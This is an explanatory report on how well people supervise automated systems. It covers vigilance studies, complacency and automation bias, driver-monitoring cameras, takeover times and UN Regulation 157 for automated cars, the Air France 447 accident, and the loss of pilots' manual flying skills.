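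Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall*. They answered the objection about the number of crews well by adding two more scenarios, which raised the test's statistical power (its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size) to 94%. They still found no effect on speed or performance. Endsley later objected that the crews had no competing tasks and that the order of the scenarios might have hidden a difference. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had randomised the order and that the crews were dealing with several problems at once. Some crews never found the solution, even though the same action would have worked every time.

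The objection about what failed is harder to answer, because good software may help a crew deal with a broken valve but still leave them worse off when the software itself fails. The control-room results are a reason not to apply the laboratory figures to expert crews, but they do not refute the lumberjack effect.

Experiments also tend to use simple failures. Only two of the automated driving studies that Kanaan and Donmez reviewed included a "systemic" failure, according to Skraaning and Jamieson. Such a failure can occur when working software acts on a faulty sensor reading, as MCAS did.

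### Changing the division of work

According to an FAA working group quoted by Jamieson and Skraaning, several airlines began by defining a strict hierarchy of automation levels for their pilots. After trying it, they let pilots choose whatever combination of automatic features suited the situation. *What to Automate* (2013) similarly attributes many of automation's side effects to designers fixing its type and level in advance.

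Adaptive automation shifts tasks between the person and the machine as conditions change. The machine takes on a task when the operator's workload rises and returns it when things are quiet, so the person stays involved. The trigger can be a drop in the operator's performance, a signal from sensors that read the operator's state, or an event such as an engine fire.

In a 1996 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy, volunteers steered and managed fuel in a simple flight simulation while software monitored the engine gauges. Those who had to take over the gauges for ten minutes partway through afterwards caught more of the software's failures than those who left the gauges to the software throughout. Parasuraman, Keryl Cosenzo and Ewart de Visser later tested people supervising several uncrewed vehicles. These people detected changes on a map better, and had a lower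 workload, with an aid that switched on when their performance dropped than with one that was always on. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), a review of 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors*, also reports improvements in performance and workload from adaptive automation.

The switching that produced these gains is hard to reconcile with Billings's principles. A machine that decides when to hand over a task has authority he reserved for the pilot, and every switch is another change for the pilot to notice. Operators could control the switching themselves, but that would add to their work when they are busiest. The two experiments also used simplified tasks, so Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about laboratory evidence apply here too.

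Another option is to reverse the usual roles. The University of Illinois' *Designing Human-Centered Automation and Cockpit Displays to Enhance Pilot Situation Awareness* describes a prototype in which the pilot flies while the automation monitors and intervenes when needed. Automatic emergency braking works similarly in cars. This keeps the person's skill and attention in use, but gives up much of the reduction in workload that makes people want automation.

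### Displays for supervisors

Better displays can inform operators without changing who does what. Vu and colleagues cite a nuclear plant study in which operators supervised better when they could see which automatic functions were running and how these worked together. Skraaning and Jamieson have run experiments on such "transparency" but think their field has become too enthusiastic about it.

Displays can also use touch. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a vibrating vest on 18 postgraduates and research staff at Cranfield University, aged 24 to 35, who supervised a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. The position of each vibration indicated the direction of a threat and, for the drone, its height. About ten seconds into each trial, a sound warned participants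 of danger, and up to three other vehicles or drones closed in. Participants then reported how many there were, where they were and in what order they had come. They did this with screens alone, with the vest alone, and with both.

After each trial, participants rated their situation awareness and workload on standard questionnaires. For the drone, awareness averaged 16.0 points with screens alone and 21.5 with the vest, whether or not the screens were on. The gain was smaller for the car. Supervising the drone was also more demanding overall, with threats possible from 14 positions at three heights, compared with eight around the car. The vest did not significantly change workload, although the study had little power to detect a change. Only the vest and screens together significantly improved participants' ratings of how well they understood the situation.

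The results suggest that touch can carry information that supervisors struggle to get from several camera views. But the ratings may partly reflect confidence, and Wang and colleagues did not report how accurately participants located the threats. The warning sound also told participants when to pay attention, so the experiment did not test whether a vest would help someone who has been watching uneventful screens for two hours.

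## Whether people can keep watching a system that rarely fails

A person who supervises a reliable machine spends most of the time waiting for something that rarely happens. Psychologists began studying this kind of work during the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on monitoring by tank crews, describes how these trained and motivated observers missed more and more signals as a patrol went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

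### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth built a plain white dial with a pointer that moved one step every second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps, and the observer had to report the jump. The longest watches lasted two hours. Observers caught about 84% of the jumps in the first half-hour, 74% in the second, 73% in the third and 72% in the fourth. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

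Most of the loss came early. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 later experiments that used simple visual signals and found much the same pattern. When the signal did not move, the loss was small and had essentially stopped growing after about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced larger losses, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. He also complained that experimenters gave people too little practice and rarely established how well a fresh observer could see the signal.

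Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* reports that observers who took a half-hour break after the first half-hour recovered fully. A telephone message urging observers to try harder also improved their performance sharply, but warning them to expect more signals at a particular time made no difference. Shalev's conclusion that maintaining performance over long periods is "beyond human capacity" is too strong for these results, since observers still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps in the last half-hour. But they missed about one in six even when fresh, which would be alarming if they were watching for submarines.

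### Why detections fall

One explanation is that watching is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than they recover. People who have just finished a long watch tend to describe it as demanding and stressful. In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) interrupted a visual watch with either a complete rest or a different task, and rest restored performance best.

Others think the cause is underload, meaning that the task gives people so little to do that their minds wander. Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras found in 2011 that switching briefly to another task could prevent the decrement, which is hard to explain if people simply run out of mental resources. An employer who believes in depletion would shorten the watch, while one who believes in underload might give the operator more to do.

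A further possibility is that observers see as well as before but become more reluctant to report what they see. Signal detection theory separates these two things by counting false alarms (reports of signals that were not there) as well as hits (reports of real ones). Sensitivity, written *d′*, is how well the observer can tell signals from everything else. The criterion is how sure the observer has to be before reporting one. The usual formula is

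*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Here are some invented figures:

| Observer | Hits | False alarms | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the watch | 84% | 16% | 2 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 50% | 2% | 2 |
| Later, with poorer sensitivity | 69% | 31% | 1 |

When observers adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, they correctly report far fewer signals, although their sensitivity has not changed. This shift may be sensible, because experimenters often let people practise with frequent signals, and participants may start out expecting too many and then adjust.

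In practice, the two causes are hard to separate because most observers raise very few false alarms even at the start. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) explains that a false-alarm rate near zero can hardly fall any further, so a stricter criterion looks just like a loss of sensitivity.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) follows this dispute through 75 years of research. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found that sensitivity fell in a wide variety of tasks. Two decades later, another team asked people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a stream of words that included some other animals as lures. Participants responded to the lures often enough for the team to measure false alarms. The team compared responses to lures and targets and found that participants' criterion had become stricter but their sensitivity had not declined.

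More recent analyses also account for lapses, moments when the observer does not respond to the display at all. In one large data set, accounting for them removed the evidence that sensitivity had declined. Klein and Feltmate still would not rule out real losses of sensitivity, and they expect several explanations to be partly true. The difference matters to designers because a clearer signal would help an observer who cannot tell it from the background but may do little for one who is looking elsewhere.

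### From the laboratory to real jobs

Klein and Feltmate point out that the methods that make sensitivity measurable, such as provoking more false alarms, also make experiments less like real jobs. The best evidence from a real job is an encouraging 2024 analysis by Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues of 360 specialists who had read the mammograms of more than a million women. As the specialists worked through a batch, they became faster and raised fewer false alarms, and the share of cancers they found did not change significantly.

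Those specialists had to decide about every image and could set their own pace. Someone watching a self-driving car has neither advantage. Over a simulated 40-minute drive in a partly automated car, people got worse at spotting hazards.

The complexity of a display does not have a consistent effect on vigilance. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments with between 6 and 36 sources of signals in which performance hardly declined over several hours, although observers missed many signals throughout. But on a simulated air traffic display, people's responses slowed over two hours with 16 aircraft on the screen, though not with 4 or 8. Bainbridge's limit of about half an hour is therefore reasonable for displays like Mackworth's clock, but it does not apply equally to every monitoring job.

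### Complacency and automation bias

Operators who rely on a machine, unlike Mackworth's observers, may become complacent and check it too little. In 1995 the antenna cable of the satellite navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* came loose soon after the ship left Bermuda. The system switched to estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. The officers kept relying on these estimates without checking them properly against other sources, and about 34 hours later the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course.

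Automation bias, by contrast, affects how people use a machine's advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023 by giving 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced readers rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy was 80% with right suggestions and 20% with wrong ones. These radiologists were looking at the images, so their errors did not come from failing to check.

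The two problems overlap, because someone who trusts a machine's answer may also look less carefully for evidence against it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a research review, reports that both problems occur in experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure complacency.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh provided the classic evidence of complacency in 1993. Their volunteers flew a flight simulation while software monitored the engine gauges, and had to catch any malfunction the software missed. Volunteers whose software had constant reliability caught only 33% of its failures, while those whose software alternated between high and low reliability every ten minutes caught 82%. When watching the gauges was their only task, volunteers caught failures very efficiently, whatever the software's reliability.

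This result suggests that the volunteers could watch the gauges but gave their attention to the other tasks. Later experiments mostly support the main finding. Moving the gauges to the centre of the screen did not solve the problem. When Robert Molloy and Parasuraman put a single failure in a half-hour session with other tasks, fewer people caught it when it came near the end than near the beginning. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, found that people monitored a system less well as it became more reliable.

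Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missing a failure does not prove complacency. A person with three tasks cannot look at everything at once, and even the best pattern of glances will miss some failures. They argued that before calling anyone complacent, researchers should work out how often that person ought to have looked. This is a good objection to blaming operators, but it is less reassuring to anyone who depends on them, because the failure goes unnoticed either way.

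### One failure in 10,000 hours

Suppose a system fails once every 10,000 hours on average, and an operator watches it for 1,800 hours a year over a 40-year career. The operator will watch for 72,000 hours and encounter about seven failures on average, or one every five and a half years. If the failures come at random, about four operators in ten will encounter none in their first five years.

At its more reliable setting, the software in the 1993 experiment missed a malfunction about every five minutes. Laboratory participants therefore get far more reminders that the machine can fail than operators of a system that rarely fails, so their results may understate how hard it is to keep watching such a system.

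Rare failures also mean that an operator who suspects a fault will usually be wrong. If the operator wrongly suspects a fault in one minute of every 10,000, they will have 60 false suspicions for each real failure. An operator who learns from this experience will need stronger evidence before raising the alarm, which is known in signal detection theory as a stricter criterion.

A driver can have good personal grounds for relaxing even though the habit is dangerous when a million drivers share it. A person who supervises a car with the same failure rate for an hour a day will encounter about two failures in 50 years, and may encounter none. A million such drivers will together encounter about 100 failures every day. If they catch 90% of these, they will still miss ten a day.

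### Drivers of partly automated cars

Google's volunteers stopped watching the road during a short trial. Studies of other drivers suggest that familiarity makes this more likely. Naomi Dunn and colleagues at Virginia Tech analysed video of everyday driving. Owners who were used to adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping were nearly twice as likely to be distracted with the systems on as with them off. Drivers who had borrowed cars with these systems for a few weeks showed no increase, perhaps because they did not yet trust the technology.

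Ian Reagan of the insurance institute IIHS and colleagues lent cars to 20 drivers in Massachusetts. Within a month, those using a Volvo system that keeps the car centred in its lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, as they had been at the start.

Eye movements show a similar pattern. Alberto Morando and colleagues studied where drivers looked just before and after they switched off Autopilot, Tesla's less capable driver-assistance system. While the system was on, the drivers looked less at the road and more at things unrelated to driving than they did just after taking over.

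These studies cannot fully separate the effect of automation from the drivers' choice of when to use it. People tend to switch it on when the road is easy, and they might have glanced away then anyway. Distraction could also matter less if the car prevented enough crashes by itself. So far there is little sign of that for hands-free systems. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, concluded in April 2026 that they do not improve safety, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

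### The Tempe crash

Uber's test car in Tempe had a professional safety driver whose whole job was to watch. On the night of March 18, 2018, the car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. As a result, it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

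Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking while Uber's software was driving. That left the safety driver as the last protection. The driver had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip and looked up roughly a second before the impact, too late to prevent it.

Several months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. A camera in the car recorded the driver's face, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its cars and began monitoring drivers in real time.

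### What driver-monitoring cameras fix

For years, Tesla judged drivers' attention mainly by the force of their hands on the steering wheel. Drivers can apply that force without looking at the road. A camera facing the driver can detect closed eyes or a head bent over a phone, and the car can then sound a warning or turn off automated steering.

In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. It found 211 crashes in which a Tesla drove into a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. The agency concluded that Tesla's checks on driver engagement were too weak for what the system allowed drivers to do. Tesla had recalled about 2 million vehicles in December 2023 to strengthen those checks, but updated cars were still crashing,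 so NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

In September 2026, Claims Journal reported that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi had written to the US transportation secretary about 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera blocked, or with drivers wearing hats or sunglasses to defeat it. If the videos are genuine, they show that the safeguards can fail, but not how often.

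NHTSA was also investigating the software those drivers were supposed to supervise. In October 2025 it opened an inquiry into Full Self-Driving after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. In March 2026 it stepped up a separate inquiry, covering 3.2 million cars, into whether the software might fail to detect problems or warn drivers when visibility was poor. If the warning failed, a driver who relied on it would have no prompt to look up.

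The agency has opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes involving driver assistance since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). One of the latest concerns a Model 3 that hit a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver was reportedly using a driver-assistance system.

Warnings change what drivers do. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot and received 3,858 reminders to pay attention. They usually responded within about three seconds, typically by nudging the wheel, and the warnings became more urgent only 16 times. But the drivers also learned how the reminders worked, and some did other things between them.

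Even a driver who is looking at the road may not step in. Trent Victor and colleagues had people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track. At the end of the drive, the researchers put an obstacle in the car's path that it would not avoid. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 crashed while looking at the obstacle, although the researchers had told some of them about the system's limits. Many had expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

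A camera can catch a sleeping driver and some drivers who are reading a phone, if it works in the dark and through sunglasses and the car acts on what it detects. It cannot reliably detect whether a driver facing forward is thinking about the road or is about to trust the car for a second too long. Some cars slow down and stop if the driver ignores every warning, which is a useful protection against sleep because it makes the car the backup for the driver.

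## Whether people can take back control in time

Level 3 automation works only if drivers can resume driving in time after the system issues a takeover request. Takeover time is the interval between that request and the driver's first deliberate control input. The time budget is the interval between the request and the point where the system can no longer handle the situation. The time budget has to be much longer than the takeover time, because a driver who has just started using the controls may not yet know what to do.

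### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a driver is reading on a phone when the car chimes because roadworks have closed the lane ahead. The driver has to notice the chime, look up, understand why they need to take over, and choose between braking and changing lanes. Then they have to put down the phone, reach the controls, act, and steady the car.

Some steps in taking back control are much faster than others. *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier simulator experiment in which people were reading a magazine, with no traffic and no urgency. They looked back at the road after about 1.4 seconds but took between 5.7 and 7.8 seconds to put their hands on the wheel.

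Researchers disagree about when a takeover ends. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that some count the takeover as complete when the driver's hands are on the wheel, while others count it as complete only when the driver makes a deliberate input. Liang and colleagues prefer the deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. The time people take to reach the wheel hardly varies between situations, so it may reflect little more than a reflex.

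Even a deliberate input does not show that the driver has regained situation awareness. A driver may brake hard because the chime was alarming, and only then see the lorry behind.

Favaro and colleagues had 40 people supervise a simulated car on a highway circuit at 55 or 65 miles per hour. Participants knew the car might give up control and had been told to stay in their lane. This happened in an S-shaped curve, with a sound and a warning icon but no time to prepare, and half the participants never noticed the icon. In 69% of cases the car left the lane unintentionally, yet all but one of the participants described their takeover as successful. Most (78%) first steered and accelerated, but about a third of that group later remembered braking.

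Measuring only the time to the drivers' first input would have missed all of this. The sample was small, and the test was harsh because the car gave up control at the same moment it gave the warning. But it is worrying that the drivers believed they had done well, because people who overrate their own takeovers have little reason to prepare better for the next one.

### How long drivers take

The most cited average time for drivers to take back control from automated driving is 2.72 seconds. It comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. Averages for the 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

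The highest figure comes from an experiment in which the car gave a 60-second countdown, and participants used about a third of it. It shows how long people may take when they aren't rushed, which can be much longer than they need.

Records from real vehicles give a lower figure. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose separate averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. They attribute the gap to the difference between real cars and simulators. This may partly explain it, since Alexander Eriksson and colleagues recorded 3.08 seconds in a real Tesla and 4.56 in a simulator. But the manufacturers' figures came from test drivers who were supposed to be watching the road, so they are weak evidence of how quickly an owner watching a film would take over.

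Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. Takeover times are right-skewed, meaning that most people are fairly quick and a few take much longer. In studies that reported both the mean and the median, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was typically 1.123 times the median. If individual times followed a log-normal curve, a common model for skewed data, with that ratio and a mean of 2.72 seconds, the median driver would take 2.4 seconds. One driver in 20 would take more than 5.3 seconds, and one in 100 more than 7.4.

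The slowest responses are probably slower in real use than in these experiments, because experimenters generally left people who never responded out of the average, and few tested anyone who was drunk or asleep. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from such extreme cases, so their data cannot establish what time budget is safe.

Drivers take much longer to retake control if they were using their hands for something else. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds on average in comparisons within the same experiment, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Moving the arms back to the wheel can take longer than perceiving the request and thinking about it, so Zhang and colleagues would ban handheld tasks wherever a takeover could be urgent.

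Mental distraction seems to matter less. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had people in a simulator hold a conversation, do a memory task or do no task before a hazard appeared. The type of hazard affected their driving more than the task did. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres than a crash scene blocking the road, perhaps because a pedestrian's next move is harder to predict.

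Drivers take back control faster when the situation is urgent. They took an average of 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in relaxed ones, where they could check their mirrors and adjust their seats first. A fast takeover is not necessarily a good one, because the driver may be swerving in fright.

People took over about a second faster the second time they had to do so in an experiment than the first. Most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, which makes drivers look better prepared than an owner who has not had to take over in months.

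Age had no consistent effect, even in studies that compared people in their twenties with people of about 70. Older drivers react more slowly in simple tests, but they may be more cautious and start sooner. In Favaro and colleagues' simulator, the over-55s kept closest to the middle of the lane. However, in one study of people who had been reading, the older group took 4.33 seconds and the younger group 3.61. Zhang and colleagues called for tests of drivers over 80, so these averages are a poor guide to someone like the 93-year-old in Tesla's video.

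### How much time to give them

Experimenters often give distracted drivers seven seconds. Studies that compared several budgets have recommended anything from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because they judged success differently. Liang and colleagues propose a simple formula:

Time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

In the studies compared, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, and the recommended time budgets left them a further 6 seconds on average. Most of a recommended budget therefore comes after the driver's first input, when the driver still needs time to understand the situation and steady the car.

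More time helps drivers only until they have enough to look around and choose a response. One experiment in Liang and colleagues' comparison gave drivers 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds to take over, and their average takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds, respectively. A very early request may even seem like a false alarm, because the driver looks up and sees an empty road.

Liang and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that results follow an upside-down U. They are poor when the time budget is far too short, rise to a peak as it lengthens, and then slowly decline. The researchers expect the decline to come mainly from inconvenience, with safety staying high, so a designer who is unsure should probably choose a longer budget. In one study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

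One proposal is for cars to predict how long each driver needs to take over and set the warning time to match. Cameras and sensors in the wheel and pedals could help, but the prediction would have to be accurate for unusually slow drivers, because a fixed warning time is too short for them.

A car also cannot give a warning before it has detected the problem. At 120 km/h it covers 33 metres every second, so to give the driver ten seconds' warning, it must recognise a problem 333 metres ahead. A map can show the end of a motorway much earlier than that, but the car has to rely on its sensors to detect a mattress that has just fallen off a lorry.

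### Warnings that came too late

Some cars on sale give far less warning than any of these time budgets. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, tested two Level 2 cars on a closed track in China. In the bends where the cars could not keep their lane, lane-departure warnings came 0.42 to 0.79 seconds before they left it. At 120 km/h, the longest warning was 0.48 seconds, in which the car travels 16 metres. Each warning also switched off the lane-keeping function when the driver most needed it.

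Neither car issued a takeover request. Level 2 drivers are supposed to be watching the road already, so these warnings did not break any promise about how much time drivers would have to take over. They do show that a driver who relies on the warning will take over too late.

Li and colleagues also reconstructed a crash from October 2022 in which a Level 2 car took a motorway exit at 111 km/h. The car stopped steering without warning 2.4 seconds before it hit the guardrail. The driver braked and steered 1.65 seconds after the steering stopped, which is faster than the average in Zhang and colleagues' analysis but left only 0.75 seconds before impact.

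They conclude that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds when something blocks the road. This figure is weaker than it looks because it adds the 2.72-second average, which many drivers exceed, to the 1.40 seconds that the test drivers had left when they stepped in. Those drivers had instructions to wait until they were within two seconds of a collision if the car did nothing, so the test procedure largely produced the 1.40-second figure.

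### Cars that can stop by themselves

A car that can bring itself to a safe stop does not need the driver to take back control within a set time. Engineers call this kind of stop a minimal risk manoeuvre. UN Regulation 157, which many countries use to approve Level 3 cars, requires it for automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive in place of the driver on motorway-type roads, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a British government page.

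The regulation's introduction, reproduced by the car-industry information service MarkLines, says the system must manage all situations, including failures. When it prompts the driver to take over, it must switch off any film or game on the car's own screens. If the driver does not respond, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the prompt before beginning its minimal risk manoeuvre, unless it has a severe fault. During the manoeuvre, it turns on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself.

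This table compares the intervals at a steady 120 km/h.

| Interval | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Longest lane-departure warning at this speed in Li and colleagues' tests | 0.48 s | 16 m |
| Average takeover in manufacturers' records | 1.14 s | 38 m |
| Average in Zhang and colleagues' analysis | 2.72 s | 91 m |
| Time budget often used in experiments | 7 s | 233 m |
| Earliest start of the stop under Regulation 157 | 10 s | 333 m |
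| Highest average in Zhang and colleagues' analysis | 19.79 s | 660 m |

Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time, and in the log-normal illustration only about one driver in 600 would need longer. A car that began braking after ten seconds would travel another 139 metres and stop about eight seconds later, so a driver who took 19.79 seconds would take over after it had stopped.

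A car that has stopped on a motorway is a danger to the traffic behind it. According to *UN R157* (2021), GlobalAutoRegs' guide to the regulation's versions, an amendment in force since January 2023 added provisions for changing lanes and for the minimal risk manoeuvre. It also raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h from the original 60 km/h, at which a car needs much less road to stop.

Manufacturers have sold few Level 3 cars, which let the driver look away from the road. Honda leased 100 of them in Japan in 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022 for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. It later raised the limit to 95 km/h and offered a slower version in California and Nevada. In January 2026, with demand weak and costs high, the company left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class. The hands-free system it plans for US highways in 2027 is Level 2, so the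 driver must keep watching the road. China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, with limits of 50 and 80 km/h on certain roads in Chongqing and Beijing.

These cars do best in slow traffic on simple roads, where a minimal risk manoeuvre is easiest and a takeover is least urgent. Their record there would be weak evidence of how drivers would cope at 130 km/h.

### Air France 447

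Pilots in flight cannot pull over and stop as drivers can. On June 1, 2009, Air France Flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with 228 people aboard. The final report of the BEA, the French accident investigator, reconstructs what happened from the flight recorders. The times below are in Coordinated Universal Time.

At 2:02, the captain left the cockpit to rest. One co-pilot was flying, and the other, just back from his own break, was monitoring.

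Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the computers received conflicting readings. At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected, followed by automatic thrust control. The flight controls also switched to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft from a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The crew had to take over steering, thrust and stall prevention at the same moment, at night and near storms.

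The flying pilot announced within about two seconds that he had the controls. By the standard used for drivers, this was a quick takeover. The aircraft was rolling to the right, and he pulled the nose up as he corrected the roll. The aircraft began to climb, at one point at 7,000 feet per minute. His colleague noticed that they had lost the airspeed readings and told him to go back down. He lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. Neither pilot called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which tells the crew to set a known nose angle and thrust.

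The stall warning started shortly before 2:11 and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying the plane applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up.

At 2:11, the aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled and began to fall. When the captain returned, a little over a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute with its nose still up. The stall warning stopped at about the same time because the measured airspeed was so low that the computers rejected the readings the warning depended on.

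At 2:12, both co-pilots said they had no valid indications. When the flying pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid again and the stall warning came back. The captain had joined them after the problem began, and they could not explain what was happening.

**2:13.** As the aircraft neared 10,000 feet, both co-pilots were moving their controls at once. Nobody had said aloud that the aircraft was stalled.

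At 2:14, an automatic voice warned the pilots to pull up. The recording ended at 2:14:28, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected, and everyone aboard died.

The BEA concluded that startle played a major part in the first moments. Startle is the body's reflex to a sudden, intense event, and it can disrupt thinking for some seconds. Surprise, the discovery that events do not match expectations, can last longer. In 2017 Annemarie Landman and colleagues asked 20 airline pilots to recover from a stall in a simulator, and the pilots followed the procedure less well when the stall came as a surprise. Startle plausibly explains the first abrupt pull on the controls, but it explains the next four minutes less well. The BEA's findings on training and displays matter more for that period.

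Neither co-pilot had practised handling unreliable airspeed or flying by hand at high altitude, where the thin air leaves less room for large control movements. At the time, pilots usually practised stalls at low altitude and knew in advance that one was coming. Airlines have since introduced upset-recovery training for such situations.

The displays made the problem harder to understand. The crew got no clear message that the speed readings disagreed, and they had no instrument showing the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the main display, disappeared and returned several times, and at times the bars indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. The BEA thought the flying pilot might have followed them. The pilots' sidesticks were not linked, so the monitoring pilot could not feel that his colleague was pulling back.

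The airspeed readings were wrong for less than a minute. If the crew had kept the nose angle and thrust roughly where they were, the aircraft would have stayed near its altitude until the readings returned. The BEA also examined 13 other losses of airspeed readings on similar Airbus aircraft, and those crews had kept control. Most crews could manage the task, but an airline needs every crew to manage it, including one that has never practised it.

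## Whether skills last when machines do the work

The co-pilots of Air France 447 had never practised flying by hand at high altitude, so they cannot have lost that skill in the way a rusty expert has. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a paper on medical AI, distinguishes deskilling, the loss of an ability somebody already had, from "never-skilling", the failure to develop one because AI did the work that would have taught it. A person who still has the skill may also try less hard because they expect help.

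These problems need different remedies, even though they look alike because in each case somebody does badly when the machine is off. Extra practice, for example, will do little for a doctor who is making little effort.

### How to tell them apart

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, sets out the basic measurement. Researchers test people without the tool before they start using it (*K*₀) and again after a period of use (*K*₁). The later test should cover what people remember after a delay and how they handle unfamiliar problems. The change in unaided ability is

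Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀

People can produce better work with the tool while learning nothing, so the quality of that work is a poor guide to Δ*K*.

People also improve or get worse for reasons unrelated to the tool, so a good experiment would randomly assign them to work with or without it and compare Δ*K* between the groups. To separate lost skill from lower effort, it would measure unaided performance at the end both in ordinary work and in a test with a strong incentive to do their best. The results would then differ as follows.

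| Problem | Unaided test at the start | Ordinary unaided work at the end | Unaided test at the end, with full effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill decay | Good | Worse | Worse |
| Lower effort | Good | Worse | Good |
| Failure to acquire the skill | Poor | Poor | Poor, while people who learned without the tool do well |

The main studies of pilots, doctors and programmers each did only part of this.

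### Pilots

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. In the simulator, they flew with the autopilot on, then by hand with the flight director's guidance bars, and then by hand without them. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

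The pilots still flew fairly well. While arriving at the airport without either aid, they strayed from the assigned course once in 48 chances. They missed 15% of assigned speeds by more than 10 knots, compared with 8% on autopilot, and 10% of assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet, compared with 2% on autopilot. These differences were not statistically significant. The hardest phase was the missed approach, in which a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. In that phase, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds without the flight director and 2 of 32 with it.

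The pilots did worse at navigating by radio beacons without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the route and sets up each new leg. None of them had kept up this skill. They remembered how to work the equipment but lost track of where they were and what came next. Nearly all could still tune the radio and fly to the beacon, but seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by at least two nautical miles. Six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no serious navigation error.

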